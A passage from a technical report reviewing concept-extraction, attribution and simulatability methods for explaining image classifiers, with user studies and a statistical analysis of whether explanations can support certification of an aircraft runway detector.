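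Finally, CRAFT locates the concepts in an image. It keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that best reproduce the image's activations. A gradient-based heatmap needs the slope of u with respect to the pixels, but an iterative solver produces u, and there is no simple formula to differentiate. Fel and colleagues use *implicit differentiation*, which works from the equations that hold at the solution. If F(u, a) = 0 there, where a stands for the activations, then

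∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

Grad-CAM or another attribution method can then explain the amount of one concept instead of the class score, which gives a separate heatmap for each concept. These heatmaps have the same weaknesses as the attribution method used to make them.

### How well CRAFT did

The main evaluation tested whether people could learn a network's habits from the explanations. Participants saw five images at a time with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for seven new images without one. They did this three times. The figures are the average percentages of correct predictions:

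| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Best heatmap method | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| ACE | 71 | 79 | 47 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85 | 85 | 53 |
| CRAFT with concept maps | 94 | 86 | 52 |

CRAFT helped participants a great deal on the husky task, where the network had a bias they could discover. This is the task most like finding the taxiway. On the leaves task, CRAFT was about one point better than the best heatmaps, which is too small a difference to matter with 32 participants. On the fox task, which required understanding complex failures, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. The heatmap scores also seem to come from an earlier study with different participants, so only the comparison with ACE is direct.

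A separate test with 73 volunteers checked whether the concepts were coherent. Each volunteer saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Machine-learning experts found the odd crop 70 percent of the time for concepts and 75 percent for sub-concepts. The other volunteers found it 61 and 67 percent of the time. The improvement from recursion was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

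Fel and colleagues also removed concepts in order of importance and measured the class score, as in the Deletion metric. The score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. CRAFT also passed a randomisation test. When the model's weights were randomised, the concepts for "chain saw" mostly represented colour.

They acknowledge that NMF needs many images and has no unique solution, although their results varied little between runs. They also acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that viewers may see what they expect to see.

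### Pictures made to order

*Feature visualisation*, which Xplique also provides, is another way to find out what a concept is. For a CRAFT concept, the software starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to maximise

(g(x) · w) × cos(g(x), w) − R(x)

where g(x) is the image's activations and w is the concept. The first factor rewards a strong response and the cosine rewards a pure one, with little besides this concept. R penalises unnatural images.

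Fel and colleagues judged by eye that the synthetic images matched the crops for chain saws, spaniels and golf balls. However, the user chooses the penalty R, which partly determines how realistic the images look. The search also returns only one peak of the response. If a concept responds at full strength to runway markings and at 80 percent to taxiway paint, the image will show runway markings. An engineer who wants to know everything that triggers the concept needs examples from across its range of responses.

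### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the automatic methods all solve versions of one problem. *Dictionary learning* describes data as combinations of a limited set of building blocks. Here the data are the activations A, the blocks are the concepts V, and U holds the amounts:

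minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The methods differ in the constraint they add. ACE uses K-means clustering, which assigns each image segment to only one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be perpendicular. NMF restricts values to zero or above.

One benefit of this account is a common set of tests. Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations the concepts miss. Sparsity measures how few concepts each image needs. For stability, one extracts concepts from different subsets of the data, pairs up the most similar ones, and measures how far apart they are. Another test measures how far the reconstructed activations lie from real ones. The results for ten ImageNet classes on ResNet50 were:

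| Method | Reconstruction error ↓ | Share of zero amounts ↑ | Instability ↓ | Distance from real activations ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

No method does best on every test, because each works under different constraints. PCA has the lowest reconstruction error because its constraint is the least restrictive, but it uses every concept for every image and finds different concepts in different subsets of the data. It can also miss a dog's head if all the images contain one, since it captures what varies between images. K-means is stable and simple but can't describe an image that shows two things. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise.

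An applicant could do well on any one of these tests with a useless explanation. A dictionary with one concept per unit has no reconstruction error but explains nothing, and a fixed list of directions, like a fixed heatmap, is stable but uninformative.

Concepts taken from the last layers of the network generally score best on the tests, but the CRAFT paper warns that separate concepts merge in these layers. An engineer who picks the layer with the best scores may therefore get the concepts that are hardest to name.

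### Which importance scores are optimal

Even a concept that describes the images well may not affect the output. A network may represent the grass around a St Bernard without using it to recognise the dog. Fel and colleagues treat concept importance as an attribution problem, with the amounts u as the input features in place of pixels. TCAV then corresponds to the plain gradient, and any other attribution method can replace the gradient.

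In the penultimate layer of a classifier, the rest of the network is linear, and the score computed from the concepts is a sum:

score = b + Σ uᵢ (vᵢ · weights)

Each concept makes a fixed contribution, cᵢ = uᵢ (vᵢ · weights), whatever else is present. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal here for concept versions of Deletion, Insertion and μFidelity. The first three return the contributions themselves, and RISE returns half of each plus a constant, so the order is the same and the μFidelity is 1. (The published derivation has a stray factor of one half for Integrated Gradients, which doesn't affect the result.)

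The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do not account for how much of a concept the image contains, so they may rank an absent concept first. VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero because the gradient is constant.

The Sobol index, which CRAFT uses, is not optimal either. In a linear layer, it is proportional to the square of a concept's contribution. If three concepts contribute 5, 1.5 and −3, their total indices are 0.69, 0.06 and 0.25. The concept that contributes −3 ranks above the one that contributes 1.5, so removing concepts in this order is not the fastest way to lower the score. The Sobol index is more useful in earlier layers, where concepts interact and the theorems don't apply.

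Importance scores for single images also let engineers group a network's predictions by their most important concept. Fel and colleagues call a concept *prevalent* if it is often the most important one, and *reliable* if the network is usually right in those cases. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90 percent of images. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the network was right only 40 percent of the time. Grouping the runway detector's detections in this way could reveal a group that depends mainly on something other than the runway.

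### Sparse autoencoders and the archetypal remedy

NMF becomes impractical with very large datasets. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary instead. It encodes each set of activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of concepts. Engineers can train it in batches on hundreds of millions of examples.

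*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the same SAE was trained four times on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. The researchers matched the concepts from different runs and averaged their cosine similarity, where 1 means the runs found identical concepts. For TopK, a common type of SAE, the average on the image model DINOv2 was 0.54. The researchers interpret a value near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts reappearing and half being new, but it could also mean that every concept's direction had rotated by about 60 degrees. Either way, an investigator who repeated the analysis after an accident might get different concepts from an unchanged network.

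The proposed remedy, the *archetypal* SAE, requires every concept to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Concepts in an ordinary SAE can point in any direction, including directions that no image produces. If the only activations were (4, 0) and (0, 2), an archetypal SAE could include the concept (2, 1) but not (−3, 5). In practice, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the data, and a relaxed version allows small departures from the averages.

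These are the results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

| Measure | TopK SAE | Semi-NMF | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed, percent ↑ | 89.5 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| Stability ↑ | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance of concepts from real activations ↓ | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Coherence (overlap between concepts) ↓ | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stable rank (spread over directions) | 141.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

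The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as semi-NMF, a variant of NMF that accepts negative activations, and reconstructed activations as well as TopK. This combination is an advance. The SAE also scores well on distance from real activations, largely because its design keeps its concepts close to them.

In the last two rows, the coherence of 0.97 means that some concepts are near-duplicates, and the low stable rank means that the dictionary is concentrated in a few directions. Fel and colleagues count a low rank as a sign of useful structure, but crowded concepts are also easier to match between runs, so part of the gain in stability may come from the crowding.

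They also tested the methods on images with known contents. Each image was a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and they checked whether some concept switched on exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for TopK and 83 percent for semi-NMF. The older methods' scores are weaker than they look because, with 20 objects, each object is absent from 80 percent of the images, so a concept that never switched on would score 80 percent.

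Few people would have thought to test for some of the concepts. One responded to the shadows of dogs, and another to barbers but not their customers.

### Scoring concepts with a language model

The numerical tests don't measure whether anyone can use the concepts. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this using *simulatability*, the principle that a good explanation should help someone predict the model's output. The husky trial was based on the same principle. *ConSim* replaced the human participants with a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, which made it possible to run 24,560 experimental settings for about $7.

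The models being explained were text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The simulator first read a description of the task and the concepts that mattered for each class. It then saw example texts with the classifier's predictions, and finally predicted the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. The score is the share of these final predictions that matched the classifier's output.

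NMF came first overall. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, ahead of two baselines: raw units in place of extracted concepts, and no explanation at all. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD) ranked below both baselines, although SVD had done better than other methods on several standard metrics. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings in a smaller comparison, but raw units came second or third there, so extracting concepts may add less than hoped.

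The explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when the experimenters hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names visible, the simulator seemed to classify the texts itself without using the concepts. Poché and colleagues also note that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods in the same order.

A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), broadly reproduced the ranking but found that both versions of the test can mislead. When class names were visible, simulators often scored above 0.7 without any examples or explanations. The classifier had misclassified half the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score only 0.5. A simulator that scored 0.7 must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

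The quality of the concepts made little difference to the average score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that class. A sparse autoencoder gave "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names led to a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation that used the class names as the concepts, so that Class_0 came with the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method because it revealed what the hidden labels meant. They recommend that future tests include this baseline, more of the classifier's errors, and tasks that the simulator can't easily solve without explanations. Their simulators were fairly small, with up to 15 billion parameters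 and no reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

A simulator for the runway detector would probably take the first of these shortcuts. It would predict "runway" for a photograph of a runway because the runway is visible. To test whether the concepts convey the detector's reliance on taxiways, the images would have to include airfields where the detector fails.

### A "runway marking" concept that responds to taxiway paint

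Suppose CRAFT finds an important concept in the detector, and the ten crops that activate it most strongly all show white runway markings. The engineer names it "runway marking". But the concept also activates, a little less strongly, on the yellow lines on taxiways, so the network has learned something like "long painted stripe on asphalt".

The engineer's name for a concept is a claim about what the concept represents, and most of the tests don't check that claim. A concept named "runway markings" would have the same reconstruction error, sparsity, stability and importance if the engineer had named it "zebra". A reviewer who reads that the detector relies on runway markings would be reassured largely because the explanation is plausible, much as a pilot would accept a plausible heatmap.

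Having a language model name the concepts wouldn't necessarily help. In ConSim, lists of the words that most strongly activated a concept worked better than labels from OpenAI's o1, and the 2026 study found that word lists had a similar advantage over labels written by a language model. But a list of the strongest examples would still leave out the taxiway.

CRAFT's recursion might miss it too, because it uses only the 10 percent of crops in which the concept is strongest. If the concept is weaker in crops with yellow lines, few of them will be in that group. CRAFT also normally starts from images that the network assigns to the class, so it leaves out runways that the detector failed to report, including those at airfields without a taxiway. Engineers should add images of these runways.

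A better check is to test whether the concept's name predicts its score on new images. The engineer collects new crops of runway paint, taxiway paint, road markings and grass, and counts how often the concept's score exceeds a fixed threshold in each group. If 95 percent of the runway paint crops and 60 percent of the taxiway paint crops exceed it, the name "runway paint" is wrong. Like TCAV, this check requires somebody to think of what to test, in this case taxiway paint. Looking at crops that score in the middle of the concept's range, as well as at the top, might help them think of it.

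The concepts also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. On ResNet50, NMF had a relative error of 0.57, so a large part of the activations lay outside its concepts. Because factorisation minimises the total error, a feature found in one crop out of a hundred has little influence on the dictionary and may be missing from the reconstruction, even though a safety engineer may care about such rare features.

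The size of the leftover doesn't show how much it matters. Take the earlier concepts, markings = (2, 0, 1) and edges = (0, 1, 1), and an image with activations (5, 3, 1). The closest reconstruction is again (4, 1, 3), with two parts markings and one part edges. The leftover is (1, 2, −2), about half the length of the activations. Its effect depends on the weights of the detector's last layer:

| Last-layer weights | Full score | From markings | From edges | From the leftover |
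|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 8.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The reconstruction error is the same in every row, but the leftover contributes nothing in the first row and almost half the score in the last. The optimal importance measures don't reveal this difference. They explain the score of the reconstruction, so they would get a perfect μFidelity in all three rows.

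For the penultimate layer, engineers can calculate the leftover's contribution exactly, as in the table. For an earlier layer, they can run the rest of the network on the reconstruction and compare the result with the network's actual output. An applicant who offers concepts as evidence could report this difference for every test image. The images with the largest differences deserve inspection first, because the named concepts don't account for the detector's output on them.

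## Whether explanations help people find faults

The tests described so far mostly compare an explanation with the network or with other explanations. People also have to be able to use explanations, and they do so for different purposes. An engineer may want to predict what the runway detector will do on a new image, or find out whether it relies on a spurious feature such as the taxiway. A pilot may want to decide whether to accept a single detection. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. An engineer who has learned that the detector reports a runway at nearly every airfield can predict most of its answers without noticing that it relies on taxiways.

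### Predicting the model's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a DEEL study, measured how well people could predict an image classifier's answers after studying its explanations. The CRAFT evaluation in the previous section used the same three-round design, with five images to study and seven to predict in each round, and its heatmap figures match those from this study.

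Participants predicted the model's answers on images shown without heatmaps, because a heatmap can give the answer away. If a method coloured the map red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", participants could predict perfectly without learning how the model works. The model was wrong on half the images, so a participant who always named the right animal would match it only half the time.

One group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the model, in case any map at all made people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues define usefulness as a ratio:

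Utility-K = P(match after studying K images with explanations) / P(match after studying K images without them)

A match means the participant gave the same answer as the model. The ratios divide the match rate of participants who saw explanations by that of participants who did not. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, and the published values equal their average over the three rounds. For example, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps in the husky task matched the model on 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of the images in the three rounds. Those without explanations matched it on 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average to a Utility of 1.34.

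The study had three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network judged by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families by fine details, probably the veins or the edge of the leaf. Participants had to learn a strategy that few of them would have known.
- **Red fox or kit fox.** A standard ResNet50 often confused the two species, and participants had to understand its failures.

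Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After excluding those who failed checks of attention and understanding, they analysed 242, 240 and 241 participants for the three tasks, about 30 per condition. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation:

| Map shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
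|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, presumably because only it helped significantly on two tasks, but Grad-CAM was clearly better at revealing the husky bias. The plain gradient was among the worst methods for huskies and among the best for leaves. The researchers suggest that gradient maps break a large area into scattered specks, which obscures a background but suits leaf veins, while Grad-CAM and occlusion are too coarse to show veins.

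Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because people who already do well without explanations have less room to improve. SmoothGrad scored higher in the husky task (1.20) than in the leaves task (1.13), but the reduction in errors was larger in the leaves task. Participants who saw SmoothGrad explanations made 40 percent fewer errors there than the group without explanations, compared with 32 percent fewer in the husky task.

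No method helped people in the fox task. Colin and colleagues examined three possible causes, beginning with fidelity. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others, as measured by Deletion. In the two tasks where heatmaps did help, the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity predicted usefulness no better. A good Deletion score is therefore poor evidence that people will learn from a map, though six methods per task are too few to establish that more faithful maps are less useful. One likely reason is that Deletion needs only the ranking of the pixels, which a program can use even when a person sees only scattered specks they can't interpret.

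Complexity was another candidate, measured roughly by how far JPEG compression could shrink each map. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies, but there was no clear result for leaves, and the fox maps were not unusually complex.

Colin and colleagues favour a third explanation, that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the model used but not which features of those regions mattered. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a participant still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness matters. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and the fox regions were generally the most alike. However, Integrated Gradients helped participants with the leaves, even though the regions it highlighted there were just as alike (0.411, compared with at most 0.41 for the foxes). CRAFT, which was designed to show which features the model used, didn't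 help with the foxes either. The difficulty of the task may explain the failure better than any property of the maps.

The study is a limited guide to engineering. Its participants were laypeople who saw 15 examples, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might need a different explanation. The even split between right and wrong answers also made patterns in the model's answers easier to spot. A detector that is right 99 percent of the time makes no errors in 86 percent of random samples of 15 images. Fel later concluded that attribution methods are good enough to find biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

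### Faults that nobody suspects

In the husky task, the spurious feature was large and visible in the images participants studied. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations reveal a feature the user has no reason to suspect. Its example is an engineer who checks a network for detecting knee arthritis, unaware that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

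The faults were created by adding a signal (a tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A network counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class. It counted as sound if this share was below 10 percent for every signal and class. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or classified dog breeds.

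Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using SSIM, where 1 means identical. These are the scores for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on images with the tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
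| Faulty against sound network, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Heatmaps highlight a tag that the network relies on (first row), but they also highlight a tag that it ignores, only somewhat less (second row). For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient map resembled the tag even more closely than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer therefore can't conclude much from a single map that highlights the tag.

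The third row is meant to show whether ordinary images would alert an engineer to the fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they would not, which is convincing for Guided Backpropagation because its maps hardly differed between the networks. The other three scores count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so those maps did differ. But gradient maps are noisy, and the measure doesn't compare two sound networks trained separately, so it can't show whether the fault caused the difference.

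TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, the faulty network looked normal. The heatmaps and TCAV both had trouble detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

In a further experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

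| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one, which suggests that some of them noticed something. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the explanations made people hesitate but would not necessarily have kept the model out of use.

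Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They also objected to the SSIM scores, because in a simple synthetic test random noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for detecting a known signal. In place of a human user, they trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it was faulty. For each type of signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 fault-free networks on images of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test, so guessing would be right half the time.

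The classifier, working from heatmaps, was right 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise over the whole image. It was right at least 84 percent of the time even on images of the affected class that did not contain the signal. The faults therefore left traces in the heatmaps of ordinary images, though often not ones a person would notice.

These results don't yet help an engineer with one detector and an unknown fault. The classifier had no description of the fault, but it learned from 140 networks labelled as faulty or sound, and every faulty one had the same fault that the classifier later had to detect.

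A fault is easier to find when the engineer already suspects it. An engineer who suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, and a heatmap can highlight the tag only in those images. TCAV similarly needs somebody to name the concept. The taxiway is a different problem because it appears in almost every training image. A faithful heatmap would highlight it, but the engineer may see nothing wrong because airfields normally have taxiways.

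False alarms also do more harm when the engineer has no particular suspicion. Suppose a heatmap highlights 90 percent of the features that a model relies on and 40 percent of those it ignores. An engineer who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the detector uses the taxiway can raise that to 69 percent after seeing it highlighted. Another engineer starts with a list of 20 visible features, one of which is a real fault. The heatmap will highlight eight or nine of them on average, and each highlighted feature has only about an 11 percent chance of being the fault. The heatmap has still shortened the list, and the engineer can test the remaining features one by one, for instance by replacing the taxiway with grass.

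Some spurious features have no shape or location that a heatmap could mark. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the image. A heatmap might show that the network used the whole image, but a sound network might do the same.

Other kinds of explanation may not solve the problem. Colin and colleagues describe a study with synthetic images in which users had to identify the features that biased a model. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped users more than no explanation did.

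### Accepting or rejecting one output

A pilot or controller who receives a recommendation needs to notice when it is bad, but doesn't need to understand the whole model. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied this with air traffic controllers in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The work is part of a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK.

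The controllers watched two software agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the plans of many aircraft together. Neither is a neural network. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that had constrained the agent's decision. With Falcon, it also showed the planned routes.

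In one case, Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noticed that the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster and judged the agent too cautious. At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers had used the display to find a specific flaw in the agent's reasoning. In another case, they saw that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation, but they couldn't work out why.

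Falcon's full plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to interpret. The controllers' trust depended mainly on whether an agent controlled traffic as a competent colleague would, and a safe and transparent agent could still fail to earn it. Their trust fell when they saw the same mistake again.

Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They report no comparison with a display that lacks the explanations, and they did not measure how often controllers accepted good instructions and rejected bad ones. The claim that Hawk's treatment of catch-up speeds is flawed also rests on the controllers' judgement, and the paper does not report that anyone checked or changed the rule.

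The setting favoured explanations in two ways that may not apply to a neural network. The displays showed aircraft and plans that the agents had used, so fidelity was much less of a concern. The controllers could also check the explanations against their own knowledge of which aircraft matter, whereas a pilot looking at runway markings can't tell whether the detector used them. For image tasks, Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

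### What companies have reported

A convincing industrial case would describe a fault that engineers found through an explanation, a separate test that confirmed it, and a resulting change to the product. Very few published accounts come close. Airbus seems to have published none, and its partners in DEEL and Confiance.ai have written more about evaluations and plans than about faults.

SNCF's work on reading railway signals is among the better documented examples. *IA de Confiance pour le Train Autonome*, a set of 2021 slides by Gardès and Fel, describes a system that uses the train's position and a map of the signals to select the part of the camera image that a neural network then reads. The network's performance was around 99 percent, which Gardès and Fel considered far from the safety requirements. They wanted explanations to reveal biases, but they warned about confirmation bias and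 listed checking that people understand the methods as a next step. The slides report no fault found through an explanation.

Fel also used FRSign, a set of more than 100,000 images of French signals, as a case study for his explainability tools. He trained three networks, which reached 85 to 92 percent accuracy, and he says that comparing the tools mattered more than performance. These were research models, not train components. Before computing any explanations, he kept all images from each video sequence together in either the training or the test set, so that a network couldn't score well by recognising nearly identical frames. But Gardès and Fel's slides describe a test train that ran over the same lines twice a month. Different sequences may therefore show the same signal in front of the same trees, and a network could learn to recognise the trees. An engineer could look for this with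 heatmaps and confirm it by changing the background.

In Renault's case, a network judges from a photograph whether a weld on a vehicle is sound. According to *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the aim is to reduce the number of welds an operator has to inspect. CEA-List reports that Renault had already shown that the system was feasible, but that quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds. Confiance.ai's partners then evaluated its robustness, explainability and monitoring. The report doesn't mention any faults that the explanations revealed, or whether the managers changed their minds.

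The same report attributes other improvements to changes to the data. Thales added synthetic pictures to its training set for detecting objects in aerial images. Air Liquide, which counts gas bottles by camera, removed raindrops and snowflakes from its images and converted night scenes to day, and precision rose above 98 percent.

*Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021), from a project with the car-parts supplier Faurecia, combines a neural network's scores with its heatmap to classify weld defects more accurately. Because the heatmap becomes part of the classifier, any gain in accuracy doesn't show that the heatmap helped a person find a fault.

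In their review *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems*, Cantero, Galafate and colleagues (2024) list applications such as LIME and SHAP for monitoring aircraft health, and LIME for anomalies in spacecraft telemetry. They conclude that such techniques can ensure interpretability, but describe no confirmed fault or product change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) observes that papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly present heatmaps that highlight "the right region", without checking whether those pixels drive the prediction.

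The programmes intended to gather this evidence. DEEL (2021) listed feedback on industrial use cases among the expected results of its explainability work, but the experiments in its slides used standard research images. For Confiance.ai, Mangeant (2025) counts 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components and 85 scientific publications, but these figures don't show how many faults anyone found. Companies have good reason to keep product defects confidential, so engineers may have found faults this way without publishing them.

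## Whether explanations can serve as certification evidence

An applicant who offered explanations as evidence for the runway detector would probably say that engineers computed them for a sample of its outputs and found that it relied on proper features, such as the runway's markings and edges, in every case. The applicant would then conclude that the detector relies on proper features throughout its operational design domain and therefore has no unintended behaviour.

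The argument depends on five premises:

1. Each explanation is faithful to the detector.
2. The explanations are stable enough that the result doesn't depend on noise or on the method's settings.
3. The sample represents the whole operational design domain.
4. The reviewer reads the explanations correctly.
5. The explanations add something that testing does not.

Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a detector can use the right features in the wrong way. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres. A detector that places a runway corner three pixels off may still have relied on the right painted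 line, and its heatmap would look much like that of a correct detection. Explanations could at most support the narrower claim that the detector does not depend on spurious features.

### Whether each explanation is right

The first premise is hard to establish, because fidelity metrics disagree with one another and none has an accepted pass mark. Two of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed also noted that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct, whereas an explanation can be wrong even when everyone involved has acted honestly. Fresz and colleagues ask who would then be responsible. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee correctness with current methods, and certifiers would need to know a lot about explainability to check how an explanation was produced.

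If a heatmap gives the taxiway no weight, engineers could check this by replacing the taxiway with grass in the image and rerunning the detector. But the main evidence would then be the detector's response to the altered image, and the heatmap would only have helped them choose what to test.

One interviewee with a background in neuroscience doubted that explanations could ever be correct. The interviewee saw them as justifications after the fact, like the reasons people give for intuitive decisions, and held that only the full calculation from input to output explains a network. This standard is stricter than certification needs, because an authority that wants to know whether the taxiway affects the network's output doesn't need an account of every multiplication.

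As for stability, the interviewees had encountered methods whose results they could not reproduce. Engineers can fix part of this by recording the software versions and random seeds. Sensitivity to the method's settings, such as the baseline, is harder to fix. A strict rule would be to count an image as clean only if it is clean under each of several settings agreed in advance.

### What 300 clean heatmaps show

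Suppose engineers draw 300 images independently from the operational design domain and find no *spurious case*, meaning an output that depends on a spurious feature. If the true rate of such cases is p and the method always reveals them, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.0099. The engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. A common shortcut for approximating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of samples.

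Now suppose the method reveals only a share s of the spurious cases. The chance of finding none becomes (1 − sp)³⁰⁰, and the bound on p grows to about 3/(300s):

| Share of spurious cases revealed | Upper bound on their rate |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 0 percent | none |

A method that never reveals a spurious case would produce the same 300 clean heatmaps as a perfect one, so the applicant has to measure s separately, for example by training detectors with deliberately planted faults and counting how often the method reveals them. If it reveals 25 of 50 planted cases, s is at least 0.38 with 95 percent confidence, which makes the bound about 2.6 percent. The overall confidence could then be as low as 90 percent, because either of the two estimates could be wrong. Real faults may also be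 harder to see than planted ones.

The 300 images also have to be independent, which is unlikely for photographs of runways. The training images in the LARD dataset show only 33 runways, and all the pictures of one runway share the same taxiways. If the detector behaves the same way on every picture of a given runway, 300 pictures of 33 runways count as only 33 samples, and the bound rises to 8.7 percent, or about 17 percent if the method reveals half the cases. The bound is also weaker for any particular condition. If 20 of the 300 images show fog at night, the rate of spurious cases in night fog could be as high as 14 percent, and there is no bound for conditions missing from the sample.

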